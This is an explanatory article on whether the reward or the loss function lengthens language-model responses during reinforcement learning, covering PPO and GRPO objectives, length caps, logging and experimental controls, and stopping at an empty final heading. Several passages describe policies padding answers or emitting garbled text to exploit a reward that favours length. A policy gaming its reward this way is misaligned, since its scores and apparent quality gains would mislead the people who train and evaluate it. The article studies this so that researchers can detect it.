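# Finding out whether the reward or the optimizer makes a language model's responses longer during reinforcement learning

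## What it means to ask whether the reward or the optimizer lengthens responses

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of a language model. The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, a rule or a second network scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that responses with high scores become more likely. Researchers call the model the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which developers have already trained on example answers.

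Responses often get longer during reinforcement learning. Response length here means the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the policy generates for one prompt, including the stop token that ends the response. Longer responses take more compute to generate, and researchers disagree about why they appear. Longer responses may score higher, or the arithmetic of the update may increase length regardless of which responses score higher.

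### Where the growth appears

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much responses lengthen when a trained network, the reward model, supplies the scores. They ran reinforcement learning on fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B with three kinds of prompt. On WebGPT, a set of open questions that call for long answers, the average response grew from 100 tokens to 230. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the starting model was already close to the length limit, it grew from 203 to 257, and on multi-turn dialogues from 59 to 94.

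*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that responses also grew longer with a different kind of score. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning, using a fixed rule that gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Average response length rose steadily while accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, went from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek's researchers interpreted the increase in length as the model learning to solve problems with more thinking time, "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

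That claim is stronger than the run supports. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the team raised the length cap, the number of tokens at which the system cuts off a response, from 32,768 to 65,536. They report that this made both length and performance jump at that step. So at least some of the growth came from the team's change to the cap.

Responses do not always grow during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a standard training run on audio questions ended with responses of almost zero length. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained one vision-language model twice, changing only the loss function, which is the quantity the optimizer minimizes. Responses lengthened in one run and shrank in the other.

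Researchers disagree about why responses get longer. Singhal and colleagues report that earlier papers had mostly dismissed the growth as an artifact of the optimization algorithm. Based on their own experiments, they blamed the reward models, whose scores rose strongly with length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, accept that explanation for reward models, but argue that with rule-based scores the policy writes needlessly long reasoning because doing so makes a correct answer slightly more likely. Both explanations trace the growth to the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue instead that part of the growth in runs like R1-Zero's may come from the optimizer, specifically from a division by response length in the loss. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what happens in a training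 step and where response length can affect it.

### One training step

A step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and keep a frozen copy of the current policy, the old policy.
2. Sample responses from the old policy. R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, so 512 responses.
3. Give each response a reward.
4. Convert the rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response (or a single token) scored than some baseline.
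5. Adjust the policy's parameters to increase an objective built from those advantages, then start again with new prompts.

The reward in step 3 comes in two main kinds. A reward model is a network that developers train on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Developers usually fit the network to these labels with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that response A beats response B to exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)), where R is the network's score. The formula has no term for length, but if the labels favour the longer response more often than not, a network that gives longer responses higher scores will fit them better than one that ignores length. A verifiable reward is a rule-based score, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Its rules don't mention length, but it can still favour long responses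 if the policy gets more answers right when it writes more.

Steps 4 and 5 rest on the policy gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters θ to raise the expected reward. For a prompt q and a response o with tokens o₁, o₂ and so on, it is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\,\big(R(q,o) - B\big)\right]$$

where π is the policy, |o| is the response length, R is the reward and B is the baseline. The term in brackets, R − B, is the advantage. Its sign decides the direction of the update: every token of a response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

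Subtracting a baseline B makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average, as long as B does not depend on the token in question. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and B only multiplies that 0.

The two algorithms that matter most for the length question differ in their baseline. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward still to come from each point in the response. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the value network with the average reward of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts this average from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

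Suppose the policy gives eight responses to a problem and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125. The correct response gets 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125, or about +2.65 and −0.38 after dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight are correct, every advantage is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. (The group mean includes the response's own reward, which strictly breaks the condition on B. The damage is harmless: for a group of size G, it only shrinks the advantage by a factor of (G−1)/G compared with averaging over the other responses.)

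### Where length enters the objectives

Both algorithms maximize a clipped objective. Write ρ for the ratio between the probability that the current policy gives a token and the probability that the old policy gave it, and Â for the estimated advantage. PPO's objective is

$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

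The clip removes any further gain from changing a token's probability once the ratio has moved by more than ε in the direction the advantage favours, which keeps single updates small. GRPO's objective is the average of a contribution L_i from each of the G responses in a group:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} L_i\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big\}$$

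The last term is a KL penalty. It grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the model that training started from, and β sets its strength.

Neither objective contains a target for length, but length can still influence the update in several ways. Responses change length because an update makes the stop token more or less likely at some point, or because the policy learns to write text that takes longer to reach a natural end.

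Response length most plainly affects the optimizer's update through the sum over tokens. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a 1,000-token response contributes 1,000 terms and a 100-token response contributes 100.

GRPO's formula also includes the factor 1/|o|, which averages over each response's own tokens. This is called per-response normalization. Liu, Chen and colleagues derive the objective from the policy gradient and conclude that it should include neither this factor nor the standard deviation.

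An algorithm's name doesn't reliably show whether its loss is divided by response length, so finding out what a given run did requires looking at the code. PPO's formula has no such divisor, but Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source code bases and found it in the PPO loss of all five. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), gives PPO both with and without the divisor. Li and colleagues write GRPO without it. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the objective at the level of whole responses, with neither a token sum nor a divisor, and cites *DeepSeekMath*, which includes the divisor explicitly.

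The KL penalty brings in length differently in the two algorithms. In PPO for language models, the practice is to subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, so

$$r_t = r_{\text{model}} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

and the penalties accumulate over the response. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may implicitly penalize length and stop responses from growing. In GRPO the penalty sits in the loss, inside the average over tokens, so a long response does not carry a larger total. The suggestion is plausible but it cannot be the whole story for PPO, because Singhal and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty towards the SFT model and still saw responses on WebGPT more than double.

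The length cap also affects training, though it is not part of the formula. A response that hits the cap before giving its final answer will normally score 0 under a verifiable reward, so the cap lowers the reward of the longest responses. It also prevents us from observing how long they would have been.

The reward may also include a length term, even when a paper calls the reward verifiable. Liu, Yin and colleagues add a penalty for overlong responses to their accuracy and format scores. For their vision-language model, with a cap of 4,096 tokens, the penalty starts at 3,584 tokens and reaches −0.3 at the cap.

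### Two definitions of growth

Testing whether the reward or the optimizer lengthens responses requires comparing runs. The question has no clear meaning for a single run, because every update uses both.

- Reward-driven growth is the part of length growth that changes when the experimenter changes the reward's preference for length and holds everything else fixed.
- Optimizer-driven growth is the part that changes when the experimenter changes the loss, its normalization or its regularizers and holds the reward fixed.

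A KL penalty counts as a regularizer here, and therefore as part of the optimizer, even in PPO code that subtracts it from the reward. A penalty on overlong responses counts as part of the reward.

Reward-driven and optimizer-driven growth need not add up to the total. Suppose the ordinary run adds 600 tokens, a run without the length preference in the reward adds 200, and a run with the original reward but a different loss adds 300. Reward-driven growth is then 400 tokens and optimizer-driven growth is 300, for a sum of 700. The loss multiplies advantages that come from the reward, so changing either one alters the other's effect. Either part can also be negative, as when a loss limits growth that the reward would otherwise produce.

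If response length and reward both rise during training, that does not show whether the reward or the optimizer is making responses longer. Both would rise if the reward favours long responses, but also if the loss pushes length up while the policy gets better at the task for unrelated reasons.

The timing of length growth is at most a hint about its cause. Liu, Chen and colleagues observed that responses under GRPO kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed, which fits an optimizer effect. It also fits a reward that is still slightly higher for longer responses, the explanation Li and colleagues propose for verifiable rewards.

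Changing the training data does not separate the reward's effect from the optimizer's either. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same model with the same loss on two selections of problems. Response length collapsed when they used only visual reasoning questions, but grew when they added harder mathematics problems. They attribute the growth to the reward, arguing that the harder problems need more complex reasoning. That may be right, but harder problems also lead to more wrong answers, and by their own analysis of the loss, a low success rate itself lengthens responses. Adding the problems therefore changes both which responses earn reward and how the loss affects length.

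Reward-driven growth in response length can be useful or spurious. If a policy solves more problems when it reasons for longer, a verifiable reward favours longer responses, and the growth that follows is reward-driven. DeepSeek's reading of R1-Zero and the complaint that a reward model overrates padding are both claims about reward-driven growth. Singhal and colleagues allow that length can be a legitimate thing to optimize, because a longer answer may be more informative. Optimizer-driven growth can also be useful, since the extra tokens may help the policy reach the answer.

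### Two questions that papers run together

What caused responses to grow longer is a separate question from how much of the measured gain in quality is due to length. A paper can answer one without answering the other.

Singhal and colleagues found, roughly, that when they trained a policy on a reward that counts only length, a judge liked the result almost as much as the result of ordinary training. This held on all three of their datasets. The experiment indicates how much of the gain a policy can get by increasing length alone, but not whether the ordinary reward made responses longer in the ordinary run. If someone changes the loss and the responses stop growing, that answers the question of what caused the growth in that run. Finding out whether the earlier, longer responses were any better requires a separate comparison.

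Responses can therefore grow for the same reason in two runs that differ in how much quality improves. With a reward model that overrates long text, the reward drives the growth, and most of the apparent gain in quality may only reflect the reward model's preference for length. With a verifiable reward on hard mathematics, the reward may also drive the growth, but the gain in correct answers is real. That gain can still be "due to length" in the sense that cutting the responses short would lose it.

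The controls that researchers use divide along the same line.

| Control | What the experimenter changes | What caused the growth? | How much of the gain is due to length? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-only reward | The reward counts length and nothing else | Only in part: it tests what happens when length is all that pays | Yes |
| Length preference removed from the reward | The reward model, its data or its scores | Yes, the reward-driven part | In part, if quality is measured as well |
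| Different loss normalization | The divisor in the loss, with the reward fixed | Yes, the optimizer-driven part | Only with a separate quality comparison |
| Constant or random reward | The reward carries no information about the response | Yes, for growth that needs no informative reward | No |
| Comparison at equal length | Nothing in training, only the evaluation | No | Yes |

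## What to measure before running any control

A control compares the lengths of responses from two training runs. Those lengths can differ for reasons other than the reward's preference for length or the form of the loss. One run may have harder problems or a higher length cap, or its policy may have stopped producing the stop token. Average length and average reward alone can't reveal which of these happened, and recovering a missing number means training again. An experimenter should therefore log six quantities at every checkpoint:

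- Mean and median length on a fixed set of prompts that never appear in training, sampled with the same temperature and cap each time. The two averages separate when a few responses run on. Suppose 90% of responses take 2,000 tokens and 10% repeat themselves up to a cap of 20,000. The mean is 3,800 and the median 2,000. If the share of runaway responses doubles, the mean climbs to 5,600 while the median stays put.
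- Length of correct and of incorrect responses separately, with the number of each. Average length moves whenever accuracy moves, even if neither kind of response changes.
- Share of responses that hit the cap. Their true length is unknown, so the mean is only a lower bound. The median is still exact as long as fewer than half of the responses reach the cap.
- Share of responses that end with a stop token. This and the share at the cap should add up to 100%. If they don't, the code is ending responses by some other rule, such as a stop phrase.
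- Length of the reasoning and of the final answer, counted separately in tokens.
- Correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt. Pooling responses over prompts gives a different number, often with a different sign.

Response length should be logged throughout training, because whether it appears to grow depends on which steps are compared. In *GeometryZero*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on geometry problems and found that the responses of their 7B models lengthened for a few steps, then shortened, then lengthened again. They guess that the first rise comes from the format reward, which the model earns for writing its reasoning before its answer. Their own method also adds a bonus for length, but the 7B model they trained with plain GRPO followed the same pattern without that bonus. Logging the format and accuracy scores separately would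 partially check their guess, since the format score should climb during the same few steps if they are right.

### Why incorrect responses are longer

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the lengths of correct and incorrect responses from four models on three benchmarks. Incorrect responses were longer on average in all twelve combinations. These are their figures, in tokens, for MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and AIME 2024, with the number of responses in brackets:

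| Model | MATH500, correct | MATH500, incorrect | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 (3,314) | 11,519 (686) | 7,462 (72) | 14,269 (168) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 (1,858) | 10,436 (142) | 6,953 (64) | 14,576 (56) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 (5,946) | 815 (2,054) | 779 (51) | 989 (429) |
| Phi-4 | 529 (6,397) | 1,107 (1,603) | 932 (80) | 1,333 (400) |

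Fatemi and colleagues use these numbers to challenge the belief that accuracy requires very long reasoning. The numbers show that long responses are often wrong, but not that length causes the errors, because each average pools responses to easy and hard problems.

Suppose we sample the same number of responses to each of two problems. The model solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. Its responses average about 2,000 tokens on the easy problem and 12,000 on the hard one, whether or not they are correct. Nine in ten correct responses come from the easy problem, so correct responses average 0.9 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 12,000 = 3,000 tokens. Incorrect ones average 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 12,000 = 11,000. This gap is close to the one in the first row of the table, even though length has no effect on correctness in this example.

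The gap can also arise because errors make responses longer. Fatemi and colleagues describe dead ends, where a model repeats itself endlessly or wanders off the problem. Such a response is long because it has already failed, and cutting it short wouldn't make it correct.

A change in accuracy can shift the average response length on a training curve even if correct and incorrect responses keep their old lengths. The 1.5B model in the first row answered 83% of its MATH500 samples correctly, and its responses averaged about 4,890 tokens overall. If training raised accuracy to 90% and left both lengths the same, the overall average would drop by about 570 tokens, to about 4,320.

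Measuring length only on solved problems introduces a different bias. As the policy improves, it solves harder questions, and average length on the solved questions would rise even if the policy never lengthened its response to any one of them. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained base models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters and tracked response length on simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt within a batch. Length kept growing, and they concluded that the model was padding its answers to problems it could already solve. That may be true, but the changing set of questions could also have contributed to the growth. Choosing the questions once, from those that the starting model solves nearly every time, and following the same list to the end avoids this bias.

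### Reward and length within one prompt

The two-problem example also shows why the correlation between reward and length has to come from responses to one prompt. Write R for the reward, L for the length and q for the prompt. The covariance over all responses splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R, L) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Cov}(R, L \mid q)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid q],\ \mathbb{E}[L \mid q]\big)$$

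The first part compares responses to the same prompt, and the second compares different prompts. The second part is negative whenever hard prompts get long responses. In the example, the first part is 0, yet the pooled correlation is about −0.8.

Differences between prompts drop out of GRPO's advantages because of the group-mean baseline, and out of PPO's as far as the value network predicts each prompt's average reward. The part that bears on the update is therefore the first one. Suppose an update multiplied the probability of each response by 1 + ηA, where A is its advantage and η a small step size. The expected length on that prompt would then change by

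$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L \mid q] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, L \mid q)$$

If the reward is 1 or 0 and the success rate is p, the covariance between reward and response length equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average lengths of correct and incorrect responses. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, with correct responses 400 tokens longer, the covariance is 0.25 × 400 = 100, and the reward pushes length up. On a prompt that the policy always or never solves, the covariance is 0.

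Real updates differ from this idealized one because raising a token's probability in one response also changes probabilities in other responses, and the loss may weight long and short responses differently. Even so, if length climbs for hundreds of steps while the within-prompt covariance is zero or negative, the reward's immediate effect is a poor explanation for the growth, and the loss, the cap or the stopping rule is worth checking.

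The within-prompt correlation between reward and length can be computed by subtracting each prompt's average reward and average length from its own samples, then pooling the differences across prompts. Pooling is needed because 16 samples from a single prompt give too noisy an estimate. With a verifiable reward, only prompts with both correct and incorrect responses contribute, so the number of such prompts should be reported too. The same calculation works for a reward model, where the correlation is likely to be positive because reward models tend to give longer responses higher scores.

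### Responses that do not stop

Tang and colleagues compared two format rules on their 104-billion-parameter model. The looser rule gave credit to any response that put its reasoning inside tags. The stricter rule also required tags around the answer and a stop token directly after the last tag. Under the looser rule, length rose rapidly while reward stayed flat. When they read the responses, they found endless garbled text after the answer. The stricter rule made responses stop properly.

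The looser rule neither rewards nor penalizes length, since nothing after the answer can change the score. If another part of training favors longer responses, the rule does nothing to counter it. Tang and colleagues hold that their token-level loss has this effect, which only a change of normalization can test. An experimenter who tightens the format rule while also removing a length preference from the reward will see shorter responses and may credit the wrong change.

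A model's failure to stop after its answer shows up early in the share of responses that end with a stop token and in the number of tokens after the answer, which should be close to zero.

### Reasoning length and answer length

Total length also doesn't show whether the reasoning or the final answer is growing. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 base models on a mixture of problems with checkable answers and open-ended prompts, with a reward model scoring responses to the open-ended prompts from −5 to 5. It measured the reasoning and the answer separately, in characters. On the open-ended prompts, the 8B model's reasoning barely changed in length while its answers grew quickly. Someone who measured only total length could have concluded that the model was learning to reason for longer.

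They then added a length penalty, and both parts grew together, with shorter answers than before. They took this to mean that the penalty brought out real reasoning, but its formula suggests a more cautious interpretation. The penalty's main term depends on how many more tokens the answer has than the reasoning. It is 0 up to a difference of 512 tokens and falls to −1 at 2,048, and the full reward counts it double. A response with 3,000 tokens of answer and 500 of reasoning therefore loses 2 points. If the policy writes another 2,000 tokens of reasoning without changing the answer, it gets those 2 points back. The reward thus directly encouraged longer reasoning, whether or not the reasoning helped.

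### Problem difficulty

The choice of training problems can determine whether responses grow or shrink. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four problems from AIME 2024. They estimated difficulty by sampling 64 responses per problem from the starting model, which had average success rates of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.16 on the three sets. Responses became shorter as accuracy improved on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO. When the researchers used PPO on four Olympiad problems that the model never solved, and every response earned the same negative reward, responses became longer.

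Fatemi and colleagues explain the contrast through the loss, which they argue favours longer responses after failure and shorter ones after success. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that a policy that can sometimes solve its problems may shorten its responses with no length term in the reward. It provides little evidence about how the effect grows with difficulty. The middle set consists of two problems from the easiest set and two from the hardest, so the three sets contain only eight different problems, and the paper doesn't report how many seeds were used. With four problems per run, a policy might also shorten its responses by learning the answers.

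Two runs in a comparison need the same problems in the same order. It also helps to record the starting model's success rate on each problem, because sets with the same average can differ. A set with an average of 0.25 might hold four problems that the model solves a quarter of the time, or one that it always solves and three that it never does. Under GRPO with a 0/1 reward, every advantage in the second set would be zero. Zeng and colleagues had a model attempt each of their science and engineering questions eight times and discarded those with eight successes or eight failures, which left 125,798 of more than 230,000.

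### The length cap

A low cap on response length can shorten responses during training. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a way to keep a policy's token choices varied, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a cap of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of the responses hit the cap at the start, and that share then fell quickly. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cap selects against long responses, because cut-off responses rarely earn a reward. All the methods they compared shortened responses at first, and the cap may explain part of that. Their comparison between methods still holds because every method had the same cap.

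Raising the cap on response length can make responses longer. Tang and colleagues trained with caps of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, using the same loss and reward rule. With the higher cap, responses were nearly twice as long on average but earned only slightly more reward. However, a higher cap does let correct answers that come later in a response earn the reward.

Some training recipes also raise the cap on a schedule. Tang and colleagues doubled it every 800 steps in their first stage of training, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, and Zeng and colleagues raised theirs from 2,048 to 24,576. A rising length curve from such a run mixes the effects of training and the schedule. R1-Zero's curve similarly jumped when DeepSeek raised its cap. Runs being compared need the same cap at every step.

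The reward for a response without an answer also matters. Fatemi and colleagues' PPO reward was −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required box and −1 for no boxed answer, so a response that hit the length cap before giving a boxed answer scored lower than a boxed wrong answer. Their GRPO reward was 0 in both cases.

### The prompt template

The instructions around a problem can set response length. In the last stage of training, Tang and colleagues paired three system prompts with three token budgets, and the trained model averaged 2,353, 8,085 or 20,817 tokens depending on the prompt. This is an extreme case because they trained the model to respond to those prompts, but ordinary templates differ too. In their training prompts, Yang and colleagues asked Llama models for detailed analysis, brainstorming and verification, but asked Qwen models only for clear step-by-step reasoning. Zeng and colleagues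 used a template that requires a summary of the thinking in the final answer, which lengthens the answer even before the reward has any effect.

Response lengths from training and evaluation are often not comparable because the settings differ. Yang and colleagues sampled training responses at temperature 1.0 with a cap of 3,072 tokens, but evaluated at temperature 0.6 with a cap of 8,192 and a different prompt. Any of these settings could account for a difference in length between the two. The fixed prompt set should use the same template from the starting model to the last checkpoint, whether that is the training template or another one.

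### Seeds and fixed settings

Two runs that differ only in random seed will end with different average response lengths, and a control means little until the experimenter knows how much length varies between such runs. Wang and colleagues trained each variant of their 3B geometry model three times. Plain GRPO had an average accuracy of 50.31 across four benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.37 between runs. Adding only the length bonus gave 50.81, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Three runs per variant are too few to distinguish these scores. They don't report the spread in length, which can't be inferred from the spread in accuracy.

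The experimenter has to measure the spread of length on their own baseline, by running the unchanged setup with several seeds and computing the standard deviation s of the final average length. If each condition has n seeds and similar spread, a standard t-test at the 5% level detects a difference in mean length only when it exceeds about 4.3s for two seeds, 2.3s for three and 1.5s for five. With s = 150 tokens, that is roughly 650, 340 and 220 tokens. Three seeds per condition is a reasonable minimum, and five or more are necessary when the expected difference is less than about twice the spread. Repeating the evaluation does not replace training with more seeds. Tang and colleagues averaged accuracy over 64 evaluation runs, which makes the score of one trained model precise but does not show how a second training run would have turned out.

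Apart from the one thing under test, the runs should share:

- the starting model, the training problems and their order;
- the prompt template, the format rule and the score for a response with no answer;
- the cap and any schedule for raising it;
- the sampling temperature and the number of responses per prompt;
- the learning rate and the number of steps;
- the rule for choosing which checkpoint to report.

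Fatemi and colleagues' PPO and GRPO runs differed in reward, token cap (20,000 against 24,576) and learning rate, so a gap between those curves can't be attributed to the algorithm. For one of their main results, they also chose checkpoints that minimized length while keeping reasonable accuracy. This is sensible for producing a concise model, but it biases a test of what drives length because the checkpoints were selected for short responses. Comparing all runs at the same training step and showing the full length curves avoids this bias.

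## Training on a reward that counts only length

The simplest control is to replace the reward model with a token counter. If a policy trained only for length wins as many comparisons as one trained on people's preferences, the win rate is no evidence that the preferences taught the policy anything beyond length. Singhal and colleagues reported this experiment in a 2023 paper, which they revised for the COLM conference in 2024. The two versions differ in details that affect how to interpret the result.

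### The procedure

The standard run and the length-only run share everything except the reward.

1. Start from a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B. Singhal and colleagues took public ones: a model from the AlpacaFarm project for WebGPT and for RLCD (the multi-turn dialogues), and one from TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, for Stack Exchange.
2. For the standard run, train a reward model on preference pairs. People labelled the 19,600 WebGPT examples. In the 100,000 Stack pairs, the answer with more upvotes counts as the better one. The 40,000 RLCD pairs are synthetic: a model wrote the worse answer after an instruction to be unhelpful.
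3. Train the policy with PPO in TRL for 150 to 200 steps, with batches of 64 and a KL coefficient λ of 0.04. To save memory they used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices (here of rank 16). The maximum length was 156 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD and 256 on Stack.
4. For the length-only run, repeat step 3 with the formula below as the reward, and keep the KL penalty.
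5. Sample responses to 500 held-out prompts with a cap of 256 tokens, and have a panel of 12 simulated annotators, all built on OpenAI models, pick the better of two responses. A policy's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against the SFT model.

The length-only reward is

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where L is a target length: 156 tokens on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. On WebGPT, a response of 100 tokens, the SFT model's average, scores 0.64. One of 118 tokens scores 0.76, and one of exactly 156 scores 1. A response of 230 tokens, the average after standard PPO, would score 0.53, which is less than the SFT model's average response earns.

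The 156-token maximum appears to have applied to the response alone. If so, no response on WebGPT could exceed the target length, which was also 156 tokens. The reward there was len/156, with no penalty for overshooting, and a response cut off in mid-sentence at the maximum earned the full reward. On Stack the target was 150 tokens, so a response could overshoot it by at most six. Only on RLCD could a policy lose much reward by overshooting, and even there a response of 156 tokens earned 0.7, while one of the SFT model's average length earned 0.49.

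The paper adds a baseline that needs no training, which samples eight responses from the SFT model for each prompt and keeps the longest. This separates the effect of longer text from PPO's other effects on the policy as it lengthens responses.

### The results

Each cell gives the win rate over the SFT model, then the mean length in tokens.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
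| SFT model | 50%, 100 | 50%, 203 | 50%, 59 |
| Standard PPO | 58%, 230 | 58%, 257 | 63%, 94 |
| Length-only PPO | 56%, 118 | 59%, 252 | 64%, 98 |
| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53%, 167 | 58%, 248 | 51%, 163 |
| Longest of eight SFT samples | 48%, 141 | 57%, 249 | 52%, 117 |

Length-only PPO recovers six of the eight points that standard PPO gains on WebGPT, and all of the gain on the other two datasets. It beats the SFT model by a statistically significant margin on all three. Removing the KL penalty, or simply choosing the longest of eight samples, gives a significant advantage only on Stack.

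Small differences in this table mean little. With 500 prompts and one vote per prompt, a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points, so 56% and 58% are indistinguishable. That interval accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for variation between training seeds, which the table doesn't report.

In the Stack column, standard PPO averages 257 tokens under an evaluation cap of 256 (the extra token presumably comes from how tokens are counted), so nearly every response must have hit the cap. Several of the sample responses in the paper's appendix break off mid-sentence. The other three methods average 248 to 252 tokens. We therefore can't tell from the Stack results whether even longer responses would win more often, but the results happen to be close to a comparison at equal length. In that comparison, picking the longest of eight samples from an untrained policy does about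 as well against the SFT model as PPO with a learned reward.

### Sufficient, but perhaps not necessary

The length-only run shows what a length reward can produce with this optimizer and starting model, but not what the learned reward produced. Two policies can beat the same opponent equally often, one because its answers are fuller and the other because they are more accurate.

The first version of the paper contains evidence that this happened on at least one dataset. In that version, Singhal and colleagues also compared the length-only policy directly with the standard PPO policy. The length-only policy won 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD. On Stack, the two policies beat the SFT model about equally often (59% and 58%), yet the length-only policy clearly lost the direct comparison. The learned reward had taught the standard policy something that the judges valued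 and that the length reward had not. The revised version leaves out the direct comparison, and the win rates over the SFT model alone would suggest that the two Stack policies were equally good.

On WebGPT and RLCD, the direct comparison is too close to show which policy is better, which supports Singhal and colleagues' conclusion that these reward models fail to convincingly outperform a simple heuristic. A reward model could still be teaching useful things that the length-only policy matches in some other way.

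Training on length alone can show that length is sufficient for the gain, but not that it was necessary. To test necessity, an experimenter has to remove the length preference from the learned reward, keep the rest, and see whether the gain disappears. If the length-only policy had won 50% everywhere, standard PPO's gains would have required something besides length.

On WebGPT, the length-only run didn't reproduce the growth in length. Standard PPO added 130 tokens to the SFT model's average, while length-only PPO added 18.

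### Winning at 118 tokens

The WebGPT result shows that the judges were responding to more than length. The length-only policy won 56% of its comparisons, even though its responses were about half as long as standard PPO's. Its responses were also shorter than the longest of eight SFT samples, which averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. In RLCD, the win rate fell as length rose, from 64% at 98 tokens to 52% at 117 and 51% at 163.

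Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the KL penalty is the explanation. A policy can lengthen its responses by repeating itself, but such text would probably be unlikely under the SFT model, so the penalty would be large. The policy would then have to write longer responses that still resemble the SFT model's writing, and the extra tokens in such text tend to describe something. They cite as evidence the drop in win rate on WebGPT and RLCD when the penalty is removed.

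On WebGPT, each extra token adds 1/156, or about 0.0064, to the reward. With λ at 0.04, lengthening a response increases the reward minus the KL penalty only while an extra token adds less than 0.0064/0.04 = 0.16 nats of KL divergence (a nat is the unit of information when logarithms are natural). A policy that drifts far from the SFT model quickly exceeds that limit, which would explain why the average length stopped at 118 tokens instead of reaching 156.

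There are reasons to doubt this, however. Once a text starts to loop, a language model often gives high probability to another repetition, so continuing the loop may add little to the KL. The runs without the penalty also differ in length, not only in KL. Their averages on WebGPT and RLCD (167 and 163 tokens) are above the training cap, so many of those responses must have continued past the last position where training had scored a token. The judges may have marked them down for failing to end.

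A third explanation, which doesn't depend on descriptive writing, is that the policy has the most to gain from a length reward on its shortest answers. In one of the paper's examples, a multiple-choice question about what a magnet can separate, the SFT model replied with a few words and chose the wrong option. If the length-only run added 90 tokens to one answer in five and left the rest unchanged, the mean length would rise by 18 tokens, as it did, and the judges' verdict could change on exactly those prompts.

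Three runs would help to tell these apart:

- Vary λ (say 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.12) and adjust L for each value so that all the policies end at the same mean length. If the KL penalty improves what the extra tokens contain, the win rate should rise with λ and the share of repeated phrases should fall. If it only keeps responses short, the win rates should coincide.
- Set L to the SFT model's average of 100 tokens. The reward then favours lengthening short answers and shortening long ones, with little change in the mean. A win rate well above 50% would point to the short answers.
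- Reward some irrelevant surface property, such as the share of words that begin with a vowel, under the same KL penalty. If this policy also beats the SFT model, the gain comes from something PPO does in this setup whatever it optimizes.

The first run matters most because it tests the published hypothesis directly. All three need the KL divergence logged as well as the lengths.

### What the control leaves open

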